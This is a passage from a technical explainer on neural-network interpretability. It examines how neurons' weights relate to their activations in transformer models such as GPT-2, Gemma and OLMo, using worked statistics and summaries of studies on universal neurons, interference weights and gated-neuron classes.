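| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

The autoencoder baselines describe a neuron by the learned features whose vectors align best with its weights. ROTATE beat them in every comparison, but many of its descriptions still failed the first test in three of the four layers (42% in layer 22 of Llama and more than half in both layers of Gemma). A simpler baseline took the top 50 tokens of the plain projection, masked them and repeated the process. On 20 Gemma neurons, 10% of its descriptions passed and the judge matched 4% of the texts, so the plain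 list of top tokens seems to be a poor guide to what activates a neuron in these layers.

The team also removed single channels from the reading weights and recomputed the activations. Removing the channel best aligned with an input brought the activation close to zero, while removing another channel barely changed it. The first result is partly a consequence of choosing the channel with the largest v·x. An activation depends on w·x, so removing that channel tends to subtract the most. The second result is more informative because it shows that the channels can be removed separately.

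A judge usually preferred ROTATE's descriptions, which merged a neuron's channels into one description, to those based on the most activating texts. The advantage was largest on moderately activating texts, where ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with one strong baseline. On the strongest activations, ROTATE roughly tied with a baseline that combined activating texts with plain projection. All the comparisons used texts that activate the neuron, so they did not penalize descriptions for listing topics to which the neuron does not respond.

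A gated neuron's weights can suggest the topic it responds to without determining the sign of its activation. For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an "until" channel in both of its reading vectors, and its activation on "it wasn't until 1817" is −4.53. The negative sign comes from w_in·x, which Avrahamy and colleagues had to compute on the actual input. ROTATE also finds only what aligns with the vocabulary, so, as they acknowledge, it misses the entropy neurons described in the previous section and neurons that track position in the text.

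Weights are easier to decompose in some networks, such as those with bilinear layers, which are gated layers without the Swish function. Avrahamy and colleagues cite 2025 work on these layers by Michael Pearce and colleagues. A neuron's activation in a bilinear layer is (w_gate·x) × (w_in·x). With w_gate = (0, 1) and w_in = (1, 0), this is the product of the two input numbers. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so standard linear algebra can split it exactly into components. Most current language models use Swish, which rules out an exact decomposition of this kind.

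### Why the distribution of inputs matters

A unit's reading weights contain no information about which inputs it receives, so it is hard to predict from them even whether two units tend to be active together.

Let the units' weighted sums be s₁ = w₁ᵀx and s₂ = w₂ᵀx, where wᵀx is another way to write w·x. The biases do not affect a correlation, so they can be left out. Let μ be the average input and Σ the covariance matrix, whose entries show how each pair of input numbers varies together. The covariance of the two sums is

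Cov(s₁, s₂) = E[w₁ᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀw₂] = w₁ᵀΣw₂

where E means the average over inputs. The weights are constants, so they can move outside the average, and what remains inside is Σ. In the same way, the variance of s₁ is w₁ᵀΣw₁. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(s₁, s₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ cancels and the formula reduces to the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Otherwise, the cosine can differ from the value the formula gives.

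Two units can have weight vectors at right angles and still have strongly correlated weighted sums. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, and the first unit's sum is the first input while the second unit's sum is the second input. If both inputs have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, then both sums have a variance of 1 and w₁ᵀΣw₂ = 0.9, so the correlation between the sums is 0.9.

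The cosine between two units' weight vectors can also overstate the correlation between their weighted sums. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, but if the two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.01 and 1, the correlation between the sums is only 0.10, because the input that both units share hardly varies.

A researcher can correct much of this by measuring Σ once per layer. For the GPT-2 model with 1,024 numbers in its stream, Σ has about 525,000 distinct entries, and together with the weights it gives the correlation for all 8.4 million pairs of neurons in a layer. But measuring Σ requires running the network on text, and different text gives a different Σ. The correlations between units can therefore change when the text changes from news articles to computer code, even though the weights stay the same.

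Also, the formula applies to the weighted sums, not to the activations. ReLU changes positive and negative correlations by different amounts. If two sums are jointly normal with a mean of zero, a correlation of 0.9 between them becomes about 0.87 between the activations, but a correlation of −0.9 becomes only about −0.45. ReLU sets every negative sum to zero, however negative it is, which erases much of the tendency for one sum to be low when the other is high.

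### Strong connections that are never used

The effect of a connection between layers also depends on the input. An earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by the connection strength, so it cannot activate a later unit if it is inactive whenever that unit is active, however strong the connection is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between learned features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

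In 2025 they proposed weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two units are active together. One version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA = V × E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]

where V is the virtual weight, a_i is the activation of the earlier unit and a_j that of the later one. Suppose the later unit has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four inputs. One earlier unit connects to it with V = 0.6 but has activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The two are never active together, so the product a_i × a_j is always zero and so is the score. A second earlier unit has V = 0.1 and activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average product is (2 + 6)/4 = 2 and the average of a_j is 1, so the score is 0.2. The weaker connection comes out ahead.

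This correction misses inhibition. If the first connection were −0.6, the earlier unit might be keeping the later one inactive on the first two inputs, but the connection's score would still be zero. The scores also depend heavily on the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA often differs substantially from the raw weights, so the choice of dataset affects which connections seem important.

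### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition creates another kind of misleading connection. Suppose a network has to copy three unrelated features through a stream with only two numbers. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. If the next layer reads each feature along the direction assigned to it, every feature connects to its own copy with a strength of 1 and to each of the other two copies with a strength of −0.5, although the task doesn't require those other connections.

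These unwanted connections are interference weights. They don't affect the output when only one feature is active. With the first feature at 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. But if the first two features are both at 1, their sums are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. These errors are tolerable when features rarely occur together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this kind, for example with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They consider defining interference either as the difference between a network's actual weight and the weight it would have with enough room for every feature, or as any weight whose removal would leave the loss unchanged or lower it. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the wanted weights were positive in both, but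 the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

In a more complicated version, the sizes of the two kinds of weight overlapped, so no size threshold could separate them. The team compared substitutes that take less computation than measuring every weight's effect on the loss. These included the weight's size, how often it has any influence, and co-activation scores like those above. The team describes the note as very preliminary.

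In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for interference in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the network correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

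The team scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness, which is cheaper to compute, estimates how much it changes the predicted probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the token scores, and Var_p is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 2 to the score of one token and nothing to the others, the variance is 4p(1 − p). The effectiveness is 0.42 for a token with a probability of 30%, and about 0.002 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the network makes very improbable, as with "utions".

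Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. Across the network, though, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of both.

Another feature, active on line breaks in blocks of computer code, shows that weights can mislead about what activates a unit even when they are all visible. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, while the weight from the line-break token is small and the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space. Ranking these weights by size would suggest that the feature depends on position. But attention also carries information about position to the feature, with the opposite sign, and the two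 contributions nearly cancel. Attention also carries the information that the text is code, about equally at line breaks and at other white space, and the negative weights then keep the feature inactive on everything except line breaks. Ranking the weights by effectiveness put the important ones first.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which means the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% lowered it by about 7%. That still leaves far too many weights to read. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. They suspect that a better choice of units would help more than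 a better score.

Measuring effectiveness required running the network on about 537 million tokens. The network was unusually simple, with no normalisation or biases. The team warns that its measures would be hard to apply to the largest models.

### Correlated activity and connections

In mouse visual cortex, functional connectomics showed a weak tendency for connected neurons to respond alike. Whether the same holds in an artificial network depends partly on what counts as a connection. In neuroscience, functional connectivity means a statistical relation between the activity of two brain regions, whether or not fibres join them, and researchers also use the term for artificial networks. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) runs a trained network on a set of inputs and maps the absolute correlation between the activations of every pair of hidden neurons,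 so its map of connections does not include the network's weights.

Two neurons can be strongly connected on such a map even when neither can influence the other. Neurons in the same layer of a transformer, for example, cannot affect each other at a single position in the text, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Yet the sums for the pair with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) had a correlation of 0.9, only because their inputs varied together.

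A shared source can also make two neurons correlate when neither affects the other. Suppose neurons A and B both copy the activity of an earlier neuron C, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as C. Their correlation is 0.5, but ablating A never changes B. If an experimenter holds C's activation constant, the correlation disappears. Partial correlation, which Songdechakraiwut and Wu list as an alternative measure, estimates this controlled correlation from recordings by removing the part of A's and B's activity that C predicts. It works only if the researcher has recorded the shared source.

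Connected units can also be almost uncorrelated. Suppose an earlier unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and it connects to a later unit with a weight of 0.6. If the later unit's other inputs are independent of the earlier unit and have a combined standard deviation of 6, the correlation between the earlier unit and the later unit's weighted sum is only 0.6/√(0.36 + 36) ≈ 0.10. In a residual stream, where hundreds of units may contribute to one sum, most connections are likely to produce correlations this weak. Connected units did have more similar activity in Ding and colleagues' recurrent network, but its units feed directly into one another.

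In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) use functional connectivity to decide which units to remove from a network. They measure the cosine similarity between the activations of units in the output layer, which has one unit per class, and extract the main pattern in these similarities separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. They then score each earlier unit by how well its weights align with the difference between the two patterns, delete the lowest-scoring units and retrain only the output layer.

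A small network for handwritten digits lost no accuracy when 70% of its parameters were removed, and neither did one of two networks for sorting photographs into ten classes. A larger network that sorted images into 100 classes lost 20.5 percentage points, compared with 47 to 51 under three competing methods. The scores therefore help to identify units that matter for the task. But they combine weights with activity, and the experiments measure accuracy after deletion, not whether connected units are active together. For pruning neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, the method did better than random deletion but only about as well as ranking neurons by the size of their weights, which uses no activity data.

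## Which weight statistics go with which activation statistics

A large network has too many neurons for researchers to study each one as closely as they studied the curve detectors. But they can calculate a few statistics for every neuron, such as the length of its weight vectors and how often it is active, and then check which of these correlate across neurons.

### Finding the same neuron in five networks

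Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random seed. They call a neuron universal if the other copies contain neurons that are active on the same inputs. They expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than other neurons and less likely to be polysemantic.

The team ran 100 million tokens through each copy. For each neuron in the first copy, they correlated its activations with those of every neuron in another copy and kept the highest correlation. With 98,304 candidates, some neuron will match fairly well by chance, so the team also computed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of those neurons and looked for the best match again. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, so if they match just as well, the individual neurons have no special status.

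The excess correlation of a neuron is

average over the other copies of (r_neuron − r_mixture)

where r_neuron is the best correlation with a neuron in that copy and r_mixture is the best correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches in the four other copies are 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, and the best mixture reaches 0.20 each time, its excess correlation is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded 0.5, a threshold the team admits is arbitrary. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.2% in the smaller version of GPT-2. Neurons with a close match in one copy usually had one in all the others, at a similar depth.

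*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search in the smaller GPT-2 at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons above 0.5 rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point remained so at the next. The choice of threshold affected the share more than the stage of training did. At the last of the three points, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

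Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues inspected had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to a single word or word fragment and is found mainly in the first two layers. Other kinds respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the team found a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

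### The profile of a universal neuron

The team then compared universal neurons with the others. Typical values differ a lot between layers, so they ranked each neuron only against neurons in its own layer.

| Statistic | Description it summarises | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared norms of w_in and w_out | Weights | Large |
| Bias | Weights | Strongly negative |
| Average weighted sum | Activations | Strongly negative |
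| Share of inputs with a positive activation | Activations | Low |
| Skew of the weighted sum | Activations | Very high |
| Kurtosis of the weighted sum | Activations | Very high |

Skew is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)³, and it is high when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean. A neuron whose weighted sum is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 95. A neuron that detects one rare thing should have roughly this distribution. The other neurons usually had a skew near zero and the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

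Universal neurons tend to have this profile, but it would be a poor way to identify them from their weights. Suppose 80% of universal neurons and 10% of other neurons have large norms and strongly negative biases. Universal neurons are so rare that fewer than one in ten neurons with those weights would be universal.

The measure of universality may also explain part of the profile. A random mixture of thousands of neurons tends to be nearly normally distributed, and a normally distributed variable cannot have a correlation above 0.27 with an on-off neuron that is active on 1% of inputs. Such a neuron therefore has a low baseline, which makes a high excess correlation easier to reach. Comparing universal neurons with others that activate as rarely would show how much of the profile this explains.

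### Relations that follow from the arithmetic

Some of the statistics in the table could hardly fail to go together. The average weighted sum is

E[w_in·x + b] = w_in·E[x] + b

where E[x] is the average input. Lowering the bias by 1 lowers the average by exactly 1. If the sum has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the share of inputs on which it is positive depends only on m/s. With s = 1, the share is 16% when m = −1 and 2% when m = −2. The negative bias, the negative average and the rare activity are therefore close to being one finding.

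The norm of w_in also matters, because doubling w_in doubles s. If the bias is −2 and w_in·E[x] is zero, raising s from 1 to 2 raises the share of active inputs from 2% to 16%. Universal neurons have longer reading weights, which alone would make them active more often. They are active less often, so their biases must more than compensate. Raw biases are a poor measure of this compensation because they change when a neuron is rescaled. Dividing the bias by the norm of w_in would correct for this.

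The high skew is more informative. Adding a constant to every value leaves skew unchanged, so a negative bias cannot produce it. A sum of many small, unrelated contributions also tends towards a normal distribution, which has no skew. Something in the inputs must therefore line up with the neuron's reading weights on rare occasions. The high kurtosis adds less, because excess kurtosis is always at least skew² − 2, which is already about 94 in the example above (9.8² − 2).

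### Why weight decay makes norms comparable

Rescaling makes raw norms arbitrary in a ReLU network, but weight decay removes most of this freedom. Suppose training adds the penalty λ(‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖²) for each neuron, where λ sets its strength. Rescaling a neuron by a factor c turns the sum in brackets into

c²‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖²/c²

The product of these two terms does not depend on c. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the penalty is lowest when the two weight vectors have the same norm. The sum is then 2‖w_in‖‖w_out‖.

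In the first section's example, the sum of squared norms was 2 for the original neuron, whose norms were equal, and 4.25 for the rescaled one. Training can lower the penalty without changing the predictions by moving from the rescaled version towards the original. Once the norms are equal, the sum is twice their product, which rescaling cannot change, so it becomes reasonable to compare neurons by the sum.

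If the weights have settled, a larger norm of w_out also means that the network would gain more from a slight increase in the neuron's output. Lengthening w_out by 1% must then improve the predictions by as much as it adds to the penalty, about 0.02λ‖w_out‖². Ablation is still needed to measure how much the network would lose without the neuron.

This reasoning holds only approximately for GPT-2, because GELU does not allow exact rescaling and training may stop before the norms are balanced. Gurnee and colleagues also multiplied the reading weights by the normalisation step's scale factors before analysing them, which changes the norms. All neurons in a layer share the same factors, so ranking neurons within a layer reduces the effect of this change.

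### How often a neuron is active and where it writes

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the more often a neuron is active, the more its writing weights tend to point away from its reading weights. They had not expected this strong relation and could not explain it. Almost all neurons that are active on most inputs have a strongly negative cos(w_in, w_out), although the cosine is rarely below −0.8 or above +0.8. The pattern appeared in both sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M.

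This relation must come from training, because a neuron's writing weights play no part in computing its own activation. Changing the example neuron's w_out from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, 0.8) would change the cosine from 0.6 to −0.6 but leave the neuron's activation profile unchanged.

One possible explanation is that these neurons erase information. A ReLU neuron that is always active passes on its weighted sum. With w_in = (1, 0) and w_out = (−0.6, 0), it would reduce the stream's first number by 60%, apart from a constant due to the bias. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, whom Gerstner and Schütze cite, suggested in 2022 that neurons with negative cosines might delete information under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that this explains the relation with frequency.

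Differences between layers could also produce such a correlation. Suppose neurons in an early layer have an average cosine of −0.4 and are active on an average of 60% of inputs, while neurons in a late layer average +0.2 and 10%. Within each layer, the two statistics are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the cosine and 10 percentage points for the activation frequency. If the layers are the same size, pooling them gives a correlation of −0.88. This is a real risk in GPT-2, where the most frequently active neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

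In their paper on *GLUScope*, a tool for examining gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report a strong negative correlation of the same kind in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They measured how often w_gate·x is positive, which avoids relying on the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron's activation. Their published code computes the correlation within only the sixteenth of 32 layers, so differences between layers cannot explain that result.

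### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) mainly studied the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, w_in, w_gate and w_out, and therefore three pairwise cosines.

In the simplest case, a neuron has a single reading vector, which might detect the direction in the stream that stands for "review" as the next token. If the neuron's writing weights point the same way, it strengthens that prediction, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point the opposite way, it weakens the prediction (depletion). If they are at right angles, it writes information unrelated to that prediction.

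For gated neurons, the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) carries no information because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses it without changing the neuron's behaviour. The classification therefore uses the absolute value of this cosine and the signed value of cos(w_in, w_out). A cosine counts as different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, calculated from the study's counts.

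| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

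In the conditional classes, the gate detects something other than what the neuron writes. For instance, the gate might detect that the next word should be a verb, while w_in and w_out both represent "review". The neuron then strengthens whatever the stream already indicates about "review", for or against, but mainly when the next word is likely to be a verb. In a proportional change neuron, these roles are reversed, so the gate detects "review" and the neuron adds or subtracts "review" depending on whether a verb is likely.

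The third cosine, between the two reading vectors, does not affect the class. It follows from the other two when they are close to 0 or ±1, but otherwise it may not. For example, if w_gate and w_in are at right angles and w_out lies halfway between them, w_out has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Gerstner and Schütze call this atypical enrichment, and 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B are of this kind.

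Computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model, while recording each neuron's strongest activations in OLMo-7B takes about 25 hours. The classification also covers every neuron. When Gerstner and Schütze applied an earlier scheme by Gurnee and colleagues, which sorts neurons mainly by how they affect token scores, it left more than 99% of OLMo-7B's neurons without a role.

### Enrichment early, depletion late

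Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as representative, 25% of neurons write substantially to a direction they read, and about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones, though the details vary by model. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, the next layers have almost none, and a second group appears around layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons reach 17% of the neurons in a layer just past the middle of the network.

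GPT-2 shows nearly the opposite pattern, with depletion mostly in the early layers. Researchers also found neurons in the early layers of OPT, an older ReLU model, that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that models with gated neurons have a quite different internal structure. But the newer models also differ from GPT-2 in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show that gating is the cause. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in whether their neurons are gated.

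The study proposes that the early enrichment neurons help the model recall facts. For example, when the input contains "Ireland", such a neuron might add the related idea "Dublin". The late depletion neurons would then remove information that is not needed for the next prediction. Cosines cannot test either proposal because both concern effects, so Gerstner and Schütze announced ablation experiments in 2025. *GLUScope* does not include any. Gerstner and three colleagues later wrote *Weakening neurons: An input-output functionality in transformers with outsize influence*, which *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) cites. The name suggests neurons that reduce what they detect, but a claim of outsize influence depends on which other neurons they are compared with in the ablations.

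### Double checking

In all 12 models, the two reading vectors of most neurons are nearly at right angles. Even so, the two vectors sometimes represent the same concept. For example, neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has a cosine of −0.03 between its reading vectors, yet "here" is among the top tokens of both. The neuron raises the score of "there", and its strongest activation comes after the words "here or".

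Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it with geometry. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction of a concept and the other two are reading vectors, each is an imperfect test for the concept, and their errors differ.

Combining two imperfect tests makes the neuron more selective. If both reading vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate positively whenever the input's first number was positive, which is true in half of the plane. With (1, 0) as the gate and (0, 1) as w_in, strong positive activations require both numbers to be positive, which is true in only a quarter of the plane. The input (3, −1), for example, passes the gate's test but fails the w_in test.

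The neuron can still be active when the second test fails. On (3, −1), its activation is about −2.86, so it subtracts its writing vector. For example, all three vectors of neuron 8607 in layer 25 relate to cities, and the opposite of its writing vector relates to villages and national governments. If the gate detects a city but the input's dot product with w_in is negative, the neuron raises the scores of villages and national governments. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this could help on "Paris" when the word refers to the French government.

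Gerstner and Schütze think double checking may explain why conditional classes are so much larger than unconditional ones. But their evidence comes from neurons they picked because they looked interpretable, so it does not show how common double checking is. Two reading vectors at right angles could equally well detect two different things, and their cosine would be the same in both cases.

### A depletion neuron that defies its weights

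A neuron's behaviour can differ greatly from what its weight-based classification suggests, as it does for neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's writing weights point towards "again" and a few similar tokens, and both of its reading vectors point away from "again". Its cos(w_in, w_out) is −0.85, which makes it a depletion neuron. The cosine between the two reading vectors is 0.72, so Gerstner and Schütze expected w_gate·x and w_in·x to have the same sign on most inputs, and the activation to be mostly positive.

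They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and sorted the results by the signs of the two products:

| Sign of w_gate·x | Sign of w_in·x | Share of tokens | Activation | When it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | 67.7% | Negative, down to −5.12 | The next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| − | − | 17.3% | Positive, up to 1.58 | "Again" is a plausible next token, for example after "once" |
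| + | + | About 15% with the row below | Positive, up to 3.48 | No clear pattern |
| − | + | See above | Negative | No clear pattern |

The prediction was wrong on more than two thirds of tokens. One likely reason is that cosines don't depend on the average input. Suppose the gate's reading vector is (0.9, 0.4) and w_in is (0.9, −0.4), which gives a cosine of 0.67, and the two numbers of the input are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If both numbers average zero, the gate and w_in·x have the same sign on about 73% of inputs. With the same weights, if the second number averages 2.5 instead, the gate averages 1 and w_in·x averages −1, and the gate is positive while w_in·x is negative on about 69% of inputs.

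In the cases that are easiest to interpret, the neuron also does the opposite of depletion, adding to "again" when the stream already contains it. When "again" is plausible, both products are negative. If they are −1 and −3, for example, Swish(−1) is about −0.27 and the activation is about 0.81. This depends on Swish dipping slightly below zero, and with a ReLU gate the neuron would write nothing. According to Gerstner and Schütze, no one had previously shown that this dip matters to what a transformer does.

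A list of the neuron's strongest activations would not have shown this, because the activations near "again" are much weaker than the extremes. The mismatch also affects another result of the 2025 study. To decide whether a neuron raises or lowers the scores of a set of tokens, Gerstner and Schütze assumed that its activation usually has the sign of cos(w_gate, w_in). They warned that this assumption is not very trustworthy, and it fails for this neuron.

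### Controls for population studies

Ranking neurons within a layer guards against differences between layers, but cosines between weight vectors also need to be compared with those expected by chance. For random directions in d dimensions, cosines spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If one vector lies along the first axis and the other is scaled to a length of 1, their cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d, which is the variance of the cosine.

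OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. A cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero, so if the weights pointed in random directions, practically every neuron would fall in the orthogonal output class. This baseline is lenient because the weight vectors in a real layer may all favour certain directions of the stream. A stricter baseline would pair each neuron's reading weights with another neuron's writing weights from the same layer. Gerstner and Schütze report neither baseline.

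The comparison with chance also shows that the name "orthogonal output" is misleading, because the class includes neurons with a cosine of 0.3, 19 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze saw no cluster of neurons around zero and concluded that even this class manipulates its input to some extent. Other boundaries are just as arbitrary. For example, neuron 10900 in layer 29 has a cosine of −0.4992 between w_gate and w_out, so a change of less than 0.001 would move it from conditional depletion to depletion.

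A weak correlation can look reliable when it is computed over many neurons. Each layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, so a correlation of only 0.02 would pass the usual test of statistical significance. That test assumes the neurons are independent, but they were trained together and some are near-duplicates. In GPT-2, for example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of the text.

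Testing a relation on other models is therefore more convincing than testing it on more neurons from the same model. The five copies of GPT-2 are a weak test because they share an architecture and training data. The 12 gated models are a stronger test because they come from six families, and the shift from enrichment to depletion held in all of them. An account of where depletion happens based only on GPT-2 would have been wrong for all 12.

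A study that claims a statistic identifies important neurons also needs controls for its ablations. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used weights alone to rank GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they connect to five induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a repeated passage. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their average activations removed 19.5% of the model's gain on repeated text. Fixing random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer typically removed 0.1% and never more than 0.9%, so the number and depth of the neurons cannot explain the effect. However, the ranking did not show which individual neurons matter, because fixing the top 100 removed less than 1% of the gain.

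Nandan and colleagues did not include random sets of this kind in their ablations. They report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Since the others make up about 94% of the neurons, this would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs most of its neurons, which is hard to believe without an independent check. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so a fair comparison would use random sets with similar weight norms from the same layers.

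## Whether what activates a unit reveals what it does

Researchers usually name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. They run the network on a large dataset, list the texts or images with the highest activations, and look for what these have in common. If most of the texts on the list mention Canadian towns, they might call it a Canada neuron.

The name describes only when the neuron is active, but people often take it to describe what the neuron does. Someone who wants a model to write about Canada might increase this neuron's activity, assuming that a unit's effect matches the inputs that activate it most strongly.

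A network's arithmetic does not guarantee that what activates a neuron reveals what it does. A neuron's output weights play no part in its own activation, so reversing their signs would reverse its effect without changing a label based on what activates it.

### Explanations written by a language model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the naming of neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, a language model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron. A model then uses the explanation to predict the activation on each token without seeing the real activations. The explanation's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

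OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation predicts the activations. OpenAI acknowledged that the method does not cover downstream effects, and gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences.

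Jing Huang and colleagues tested these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron was active on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to process that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions gave little or no evidence that the model uses the neurons for the concepts described.

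This result does not separately test the assumption that a neuron's effect matches the inputs that most strongly activate it, because an explanation that is wrong about what activates a neuron would probably be wrong about its effect too. A better test requires neurons whose activations and effects are both reasonably clear.

### Neurons that suppress the tokens they anticipate

Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in the later layers of GPT-2. They sorted the neurons by how their writing weights, multiplied by W_U, change the token scores:

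- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a few related tokens and leave most others almost unchanged, so the distribution has high kurtosis and positive skew.
- Suppression neurons lower the scores of a few related tokens, which gives high kurtosis and negative skew.
- Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, which gives a high variance. One of them favours tokens that begin with a space.

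Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but near the end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in all five copies of GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for incoming and predicted tokens, which might have produced the pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

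The suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, one that lowers the scores of years is active mostly just before a year such as "1970". A researcher who named it based on its activations would call it a neuron for upcoming years and might raise its activity to get more years, but according to its weights, this would produce fewer.

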